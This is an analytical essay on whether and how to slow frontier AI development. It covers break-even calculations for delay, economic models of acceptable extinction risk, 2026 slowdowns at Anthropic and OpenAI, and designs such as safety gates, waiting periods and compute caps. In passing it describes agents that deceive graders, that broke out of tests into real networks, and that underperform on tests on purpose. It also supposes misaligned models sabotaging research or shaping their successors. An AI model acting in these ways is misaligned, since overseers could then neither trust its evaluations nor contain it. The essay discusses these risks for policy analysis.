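Slowing AI development directly addresses familiar risks that are only arriving faster. In the queue example, cutting new problems from ten a year to five would halve the number open. A slowdown would also give people more time to deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which a rule aimed at a specific danger cannot do. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that more time to deal with AI's "immense implications" would probably be good if the world could coordinate a slowdown.

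Halving the response time would shorten the queue just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this remedy, which they call resilience. It means paying for better defences in hospitals and power grids, requiring companies to report incidents, and hiring more technical experts into government. They admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which is partly why restrictions on AI companies look attractive. A slowdown would not make the government better at it, and if the government wasted the extra time, the same queue would form later.

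Even a problem of speed sometimes needs only a narrow rule. After the Flash Crash, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, and otherwise let the markets run at full speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest the reverse of a pause: speeding up AI research now to leave less room for a sudden jump later. That might lower the peak speed, but it would bring the dangers closer before anyone had prepared for them, which would make it a poor choice if the acceleration has already begun.

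When AI removes a safeguard, delay alone does not replace it. Soldiers can refuse orders, which makes a coup harder. If a pause meant that an army could do without them in 2032 instead of 2030, a coup would still become easier, but two years later. A law that divided control of military AI between several institutions would address the weakness itself. Dario Amodei's advice to "intervene as surgically as possible" fits such cases. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, endorses this advice and adds that AI laws should expire unless legislators renew them, because it is easy to regulate the wrong thing when a technology is changing quickly.

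Loss of control is the exception, because it is new and nobody yet knows what rule would be enough. A law could require developers to prove that their agents will stay within their limits, but agents that deceive graders make the proof unreliable. Researchers may need time to invent better tests, so the novelty of this risk strengthens the case for slowing down, at least for the most capable systems.

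Restrictions on developers are also easier to justify for loss of control than for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government intervention extraordinary if it acts before harm occurs, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing open-weight models would burden developers for what criminals might do, whereas a law on how companies test their own agents would burden the companies whose agents did the damage. After July, the harm such a law addresses is also no longer purely hypothetical.

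People who agree that AI is new can still disagree about whether to slow it down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so different, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. That is a serious objection to a broad slowdown that rivals would ignore, but it hardly applies to a rule that makes companies isolate their most dangerous tests from the internet.

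## Whether slowing down is worth what it costs

The third premise of the case for slowing down is that the extra safety is worth the losses from delay. Isolating dangerous tests from the internet is a small burden on an AI company, but a general slowdown has much larger drawbacks because it also postpones any medicines, inventions and wealth the delayed systems would have produced. Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody can still reject the premise if they think that delay would hardly lower the danger, or that people would die in the meantime of diseases AI could cure.

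### The basic comparison

A delay is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of disaster × loss avoided > benefits postponed + expected harm from any risk the delay adds

The simplest case counts only the lives of people now alive and ignores added risk. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths, a year's delay costs 0.75% × *f* of the population, while extinction costs all of it. The delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

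0.75 × *f* percentage points

If AI would prevent a third of deaths, the figure is 0.25 points. Slow medical trials hardly change the result. If new treatments take ten years to reach everyone, a one-year delay still postpones every stage by a year, so it leads to about a year's worth of preventable deaths, but those deaths happen later.

Whether a year's delay can be expected to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points depends on how high the risk is to begin with. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A year's delay would have to remove only a sixty-seventh of that risk. The online discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action* considers a risk of 5%, of which a year's delay would have to remove about a seventh. If the risk were 1%,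 the delay would have to remove three quarters of it, which seems too much to expect.

The fraction *f* includes only deaths that the delayed systems would have prevented. Ralston (2026) argues in *Stop!* that society can keep developing specialised AI, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), and can expand the use of the general models it already has. If these systems prevented half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the break-even figure would halve. But Dario Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases within five to ten years depends on AI that can run a whole research programme, and specialised models may be a poor substitute for that.

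Counting years of life instead of lives usually makes delay look better, because most people who die are old. Suppose AI would give everyone ten more years. A person who dies during the delay loses those ten, while in an extinction the average person loses about 50 (the 40 they can expect now plus the ten from AI). The break-even figure then falls to 0.15 points. But if AI stopped ageing and people could live for many centuries, an old person would lose about as much as a young one, and the figure would return to roughly 0.75.

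Counting future generations changes the result far more. For someone who gives equal weight to 99 future people for each person now alive, the delay needs to lower the risk by only 0.0075 points to be worthwhile, if it does not harm those future people. It may harm them, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity during the delay.

Whether a delay is in someone's interest also depends on their age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, while a frail 85-year-old might have a 10% chance. If AI would prevent either death, the 20-year-old should want a one-year delay that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. The 85-year-old, thinking only of their own survival, should refuse the delay even if it lowers that risk by nine percentage points.

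### How much risk the benefits could justify

Wealth alone justifies less risk than one might expect. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The model values a year of life at six years of consumption, in line with American estimates. At first, the expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% that AI adds, so another year is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12% and the best choice is to stop immediately.

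How long to keep using AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, doubling people's income benefits them equally however rich they already are. The best choice is then to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, the benefit from consumption has an upper limit, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. Jones made up the annual risks for illustration.

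In a second model, all the risk comes when people first use the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 3, even infinite wealth is not worth a 3% chance of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years is worth accepting an extinction risk of about one in four. The case against delay therefore depends mainly on medical advances. Economic growth adds little to it unless γ is close to 1.

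Giving more weight to the future lowers Jones's acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because so many future people would live longer. Bostrom gets a similarly high figure by counting only people now alive. If they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

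These limits apply to a choice between using AI immediately and never using it, which few supporters of a slowdown are considering. If a two-year wait would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, a limit of 29% is no reason to refuse the wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, then found an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, some pauses are worthwhile.

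### How long to wait

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A patient may wait for a safer operation, but the disease could kill them first. If safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive is

best delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *p* is the chance of extinction if people launch superintelligence now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch, and *m₁* is the much lower rate after a successful launch. A negative result means no delay. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

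| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither hopeless nor very quick. Waiting doesn't help if the work is hopeless, and a long wait is unnecessary if researchers will finish soon.

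Most of these delays are too short because Bostrom sets the yearly death rate, *m₀*, at 2.5%. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years if everyone has the same chance of dying each year, but most people now alive are fairly young, and the actual rate is 0.75%. With that figure, the formula's best delay at a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for people aging as they wait. At a 5% risk and the same rate of progress, the best choice is still no delay.

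Other assumptions matter nearly as much. In the same case, valuing each later year 3% less than the one before lengthens the delay from the original eight months to 2.6 years. Also assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good removes the delay.

Bostrom also considers the case where safety work goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself. In one version, work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. At a 20% risk, the best pause is then 1.3 years. The second period of fast progress ends at that point, so the result mostly reflects the schedule he chose. His general point, that a pause helps most when researchers have something relevant to study, is more convincing than the number. He therefore favors developing the system quickly and then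 taking time before deploying it fully.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this as a case for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*). Calling it a case for acceleration is largely fair to the first half of the slogan. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and carries a 20% risk, and the best plan is to build it at once if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. But Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, and he presents the calculation as one part of a larger moral view.

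A calculation for future generations gives very different answers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk of launching AI with the other extinction risks that accumulate while humanity waits, and finds that launching at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If those other risks total 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the wait would last about 29 years and end with a risk of just under 1%.

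Another reason to wait is to learn how dangerous the technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which people do not know whether a new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning widespread harmful use that some industries cannot reverse. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen. In their example, people start with a 20% belief in an eventual disaster, which would occur after 20 years on average. If 20 years pass without one, that belief should fall to 8.4%. The best policy is to introduce the technology slowly at first and faster later, reaching every industry after about 40 years.

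A more productive technology should spread even more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. If its growth advantage is 1.8 percentage points rather than 0.6, adoption should take almost 60 years instead of 40. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

This supports keeping AI out of the riskiest industries at first, but it supports halting research less strongly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. But AI developers learned a good deal about loss of control from the attack on Hugging Face, and they would have learned much less from years without capable agents. The model also leaves out rules that make AI safer to use, and such rules could justify faster adoption.

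### What a year or two would buy

Amodei bases his case for pacing on the same kind of learning. He wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023, because people had no good use for the extra time (Amodei). Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to make later agents safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can see what goes wrong and test remedies. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, and would also give the public time to decide how to use the technology.

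In his version of pacing, companies would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate so that none loses its commercial position. That would benefit Anthropic, but it doesn't affect whether the extra time would be useful.

AI agents could make each of those extra months more valuable than a month in 2023, because a company could use the chips it holds back from capabilities R&D to run thousands of agents on safety research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) considers automated safety research essential because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he points out that the agents need time too. Somebody also has to check the agents' work, which is hard if the agents themselves are under suspicion.

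Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, divides safe development into three abilities: making the next generation of AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back when the first two are not good enough. He argues that anyone who rejects the third is in effect planning to die in every scenario where survival requires holding back. Opponents can reply that no such scenario is realistic, or that attempts to hold back would fail. Carlsmith takes the second reply seriously, and his firmest conclusion is that society should develop the ability to hold back so that it can do so if the evidence becomes more worrying.

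The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Lifland quotes Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

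The dispute is partly about what counts as safe enough and partly about how fast safety research can go. If research halves a 20% risk every year, the risk falls to 5% in two years and 1% in a little over four. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, it is still 16% after two years and takes 28 years to reach 1%. In both cases, a two-year delay reduces the risk by more than people now alive need to break even, which is at most 1.5 percentage points. A short slowdown can therefore be worthwhile even if Lifland is right that it would leave the world in serious danger.

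Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's experience since July suggests that companies can fix exposed services and missing monitors within months. It is much less clear whether they can train an agent to stay within its limits reliably, and the dispute between Amodei and Lifland is mostly about that.

### How a delay could backfire

A pause could make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training frontier models while chipmakers keep building chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the chips and methods will pile up unused, creating what is known as an overhang. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, developers would have about 11 times as much after a two-year pause. Bostrom and Carlsmith both warn that developers might then jump several generations at once, leaving society with no practice with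 the models in between.

The danger depends on how the pause ends. If developers could use all the new compute on the first day, the jump could be worse than the steady progress the pause replaced. Lifting the limit in steps, with time to test each new generation, would avoid much of this danger. Pacing development from the beginning would leave a smaller overhang, because companies would keep using some of the new chips and methods. But a limit on compute doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms, which Carlsmith notes make any compute outside the limit more dangerous.

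A second objection is that a pause would lead to too little progress afterwards. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on enormous investment, which continues only while investors expect rapid progress. A pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest. Progress would then come only from slow improvements in chips, and superintelligence might never arrive. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since without superintelligence everyone alive will eventually die anyway.

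The two objections partly conflict, because companies would not build 11 times as many chips if investors fled. An AI winter also seems less likely now that customers pay for existing models, since they would keep paying during a pause in training. The field recovered from earlier winters with much less revenue to sustain it. Still, some of today's investment is a bet on future models, and a pause without an end date would make that bet much less attractive.

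A stop could also become permanent for political reasons. Many countries have banned human cloning with no end date. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who always intends to enter the cold water, but not just yet. Each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless one dominant country or international body controlled the timing.

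How much the risk of a pause becoming permanent should count against pausing depends on what superintelligence would do for people. If it would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, a permanent halt would be 97% as bad as extinction for those now alive. A pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would then have to lower extinction risk by nearly five points to make up for that chance. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the pause would have to lower extinction risk by about 1.7 points. For future generations, extinction is much worse than a halt, because after a halt people could still live ordinary lives and change their minds later, unless one thinks such lives are worth very little compared with what superintelligence could offer.

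The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on its terms. A pause that expires after three months is unlikely to last forever, but the risk is greater with the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support.

Delay could also let a more reckless company take the lead. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction if a careful company builds it first and a 20% risk if a careless one does. A pause that makes the careless company 10 percentage points more likely to win adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, which is more than the break-even figure for a year's delay. For this reason, Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* against asking careful companies to stop whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a long global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to keep their lead and use it for safety research at the last moment, with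 the help of very advanced AI.

An advantage of that plan is that the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It may be short, since Bostrom estimates the leading company's lead at a few months. A government pause could last longer, but an exemption for national security would move the work into military projects with less public oversight, which would increase the danger of a coup. A pause that includes foreign rivals might avoid these problems, but only if someone could verify it.

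### Stopping now or saving the pause for later

Some people who accept the case for a pause think that pausing too early would be a mistake. One participant in *AI pause can be the best course of action* worries that if campaigners demand a pause and several generations of models then turn out harmless, the idea will become a laughing stock just before people need it. Bostrom adds that a premature pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to try again.

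*AI pause the case for ASAP* doubts that society can pause only once. It argues that arranging a pause takes time, during which development would continue, and that a first pause would make a second much more likely because people would know it was possible. This is plausible if the first pause is short and visibly useful. A pause that caused a recession and produced no safety research would more likely discourage another, as sceptics fear.

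Recent progress has been so fast that waiting to slow down is harder to defend. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and writes that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within a similar period and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

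If the forecasters who expect far more capable AI soon are right, Bostrom's advice to stop just before the dangerous stage is nearly the same as the demand to stop now, because a government that needs a year to arrange a pause would have to begin immediately. If those who expect it only in the late 2040s are right, researchers would spend much of a long pause today working on models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones.

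## How a slowdown would work

The more precisely a government wants to target a slowdown, the longer it needs to arrange it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the US government could order a temporary pause today with almost no preparation. For example, it could require frontier developers to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training or experiments. A rule that let safer research continue would take longer to write and be easier to evade.

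Few supporters have said which kind of rule they want. Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't have, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. He is not against pacing. He expects American politicians to try it soon, and fears that without a good design ready they will shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models. He divides the possible designs into safety gates, which hold a model back until it meets a safety standard; speed limits, which cap the rate of progress; and input limits, which restrict resources such as compute.

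### Triggers and release conditions

A date, an accident or a test result can trigger a slowdown. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls pacing unconditional if it applies whatever happens, like a permanent 10% cap on compute for capabilities R&D. Conditional pacing starts only when something goes wrong, such as a bad risk assessment. It interferes little with development while models are safe, but somebody has to judge when they become unsafe, and one company may have to stop while its rival carries on. An unconditional rule avoids these judgements but slows harmless work as well as dangerous work.

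The condition for ending a pause is just as hard to choose. A pause with a fixed end date may end before anyone has solved the problem. A pause that ends only when a company meets a safety standard could last for decades if the standard is impossible to meet, or only a week if it is easy.

### Slowdowns in 2026

On 12 June this year, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month describes early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing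 system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not explain how the framework operates, which makes it hard for developers to predict what would trigger another order or end one. A withdrawal slows AI research only if it also covers the developer's own use of the model.

OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in July followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company held back its largest planned run for longer.

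In November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety and security. They will look for vulnerabilities, clean up training data and set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models.

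| Slowdown | Trigger | What it limited | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models, June | Order from the Commerce Department | Availability of the models | Models restored after 19 days |
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Tighter security, after two weeks |
| Anthropic, November | The company's own decision | Pretraining of the next model | Due to end in January if the company is satisfied |

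Both companies set their own release conditions, so outsiders had to trust them to decide when they had done enough. Neither stopped the rest of its research. Anthropic expects its smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

Delaying only training runs also lets unused software improvements accumulate, and Lifland warns that thieves could steal them before training resumes. Anthropic's delay is a small example. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 24% more out of the same chips.

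Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a fair way to judge how much it could hurt Anthropic commercially. The comparison is much less useful for judging when dangerous abilities will arrive, because the company can catch up on part of the work and its competitors have not stopped.

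### Safety gates

The best-known plan for a gate is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
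5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to arrange a pause: voluntary pauses backed by public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor who tests every company's models, and a legal duty to pause. Any version in which competitors agree to pause together may break competition law.

Their third step might have helped in July. Only OpenAI paused, although other companies' models had also reached real systems during tests. If one company's agents can break out of a test, other companies have good reason to stop running similar tests until they understand how it happened.

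Alaga and Schuett's scheme lets development continue until a model fails a test. Many current proposals instead require the developer to make a safety case before continuing. Joshua Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the main arguments a developer could use. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try.

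Of these arguments, inability is the easiest to check, but it is becoming unavailable to developers. OpenAI can hardly claim that its Astra models are unable to hack, because both broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network. It has to rely instead on safeguards or on the models' behaviour, each of which failed in July.

This is a large part of the AI Futures Project's case against gates. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

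The other main objection is that gates come too late. Westover compares them to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and a company tests a model only at the end of a three-month training run, the model could be roughly 56% over the limit before anyone checks. Regulators could allow for this by setting the limit well below the dangerous level and testing during training. But this margin would not stop spies from stealing the methods for building a dangerous model before the company has built one, or convince rivals that the company will keep a promise to stop later.

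Gates could also discourage honesty. A company that might have to stop if its model does something alarming has a reason to choose easier tests, or to keep the model away from situations where it could misbehave. It could also train the model to do badly on tests of the abilities that the gate covers, and a model that can recognise a test might do badly on purpose without being trained to.

The argument for gates is that they reward safety by letting a careful company go ahead sooner, whereas a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers gates for this reason, though he is open to both. He would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic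 has applied gates of this kind to itself. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently delayed some public releases because its tools for detecting misuse were not good enough, and limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project described a limit on total risk, enforced by independent assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. Under such a limit, a company could choose a safer training method that was ten times less efficient, which it would never do in an ordinary race. Their sample limit was an existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed just under it for a year would still create a total risk of about 11%, so the limit would have to be far stricter if development continued for long.

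How long a gate would delay AI depends almost entirely on the auditor. If Westover is right that no sound safety case exists for a dangerous model, a strict auditor would turn the gate into an indefinite pause, while a lenient one would hardly delay anything. Gates are therefore most useful now for well-understood problems, such as unmonitored tests or easily stolen models, because an auditor can check whether the company has fixed them.

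### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also slow frontier AI development as a whole and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

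The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait would interrupt the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next, and give researchers time to study a model before it influences its successor. It would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims, a benefit Lifland and colleagues claim for a similar rule.

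Research continues during the wait because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and building the next one always takes as much work as the company could do in 180 days with the first model.

| Model | Days to build with no wait | Days to build with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 180 | 180 |
| Third | 90 | 120 |
| Fourth | 45 | 75 |
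| Fifth | 22.5 | 45 |
| Total | 337.5 | 420 |

After finishing the second model, the company keeps using the first for another 60 days and gets a third of the way to the third model. It then switches to the second model and finishes the third in 60 more days. The wait delays the third model by 30 days, because the company spent 60 days working at half the speed it could have. Over all the models, the delay is about 82 days. The delay grows in proportion to build time as progress speeds up, so the third model takes a third longer to build than it would without the wait, and the fifth takes twice as long.

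Anthropic has begun a much shorter version as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. In the example above, these waits would add 21 days.

Olle Häggström considers this offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Even if all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days on its own. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

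A 14-day delay would leave most of the danger in place, but it can still be worthwhile. By the calculation for people now alive, a four-week delay does more good than harm if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Trying a short delay would also show whether a company can keep to such a rule. Lifland, who wants a far longer wait, calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and values the practice it would give.

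The main way to evade a waiting period is to get the new model's help indirectly. Customers may be able to use a model while its developer is still waiting, so a developer could have a friendly start-up do the research and then buy the results. It could also use a rival's newest model, or run its own on chips that no inspector knows about. A rule that covers only "significantly greater" capabilities might also miss a series of small improvements that add up to a large one. And if a developer keeps training a model after it is in use, lawmakers have to specify whether each change starts a new waiting period.

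The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed nearly the opposite rule, that companies should have to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. That would narrow the gap between insiders' AI and everyone else's, which matters for preventing a seizure of power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears the incentives would be too perverse, because a company in a hurry to use its new model would want to release it before the safeguards were ready.

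A speed limit could also apply to measured progress. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government track models' abilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and tighten other limits if the scores rise too fast. Mowshowitz thinks pretraining loss is promising as one of several measures. A limit based on pretraining loss alone would be easy to evade, because a company could hold its loss steady and improve the model with reinforcement learning instead.

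### Limits on compute

A compute cap slows capabilities R&D by leaving it fewer chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities R&D or something else, and publish the totals after an outside audit. It would then keep capabilities R&D below a fixed share of its compute.

In one example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities R&D and 19% in serving customers. After the change, capabilities R&D gets 19% and customers get 51%, and the shares for safety research and for detecting misuse also grow. The company gives up some research but has more to sell, so as long as demand for AI exceeds supply, a cap costs it less than it might seem. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has already suggested that Meta might move compute from research to customers, though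 one cynical explanation could be that Meta is better at selling products than at making breakthroughs.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share of compute for capabilities R&D from 64% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of what it had. If the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, capabilities R&D takes about 15 months to regain its original compute. From then on, it has the compute it would have had 15 months earlier without the cap. Agents working on capabilities R&D run on the same capped compute, so the company could not make up for the lost experiments by adding agents.

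A cap on the share of compute therefore only delays growth in research. A cap on the amount would be stricter, because it would not loosen as companies bought more chips. Westover suggests limiting compute for AI research to 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026, or to zero.

Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about companies using outside computers and labelling capabilities work as something else, since both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A company could also train new models on the answers it generates for customers, so serving customers would also produce research data. Better methods would weaken any cap too, because researchers would get more from each chip.

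Even an honest company would have difficulty labeling its research as safety or capabilities work. A technique that makes agents follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities R&D, even if it also improves safety, so a tight cap would restrict some safety research. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Nobody would need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities research in work that its rivals could read.

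### How much time each design would buy

Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated how long several of these measures would delay AI's most important milestones.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
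| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The estimates for waiting periods and the training delay are medians, with wide ranges, from a computer model in which AI gradually takes over AI research and speeds it up. Lifland generously assumes that the 60–90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic's experiment continues throughout the acceleration. Lifland thinks the training delay estimate is slightly too low.

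Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with superintelligence as the milestone and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These results are close to Lifland's, but because both teams used the same model, the agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right. Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", and Gould and Bostock point out that it would not provide the extra year or two he has said he wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months. Westover suggests six months, and Lifland and colleagues suggested nine.

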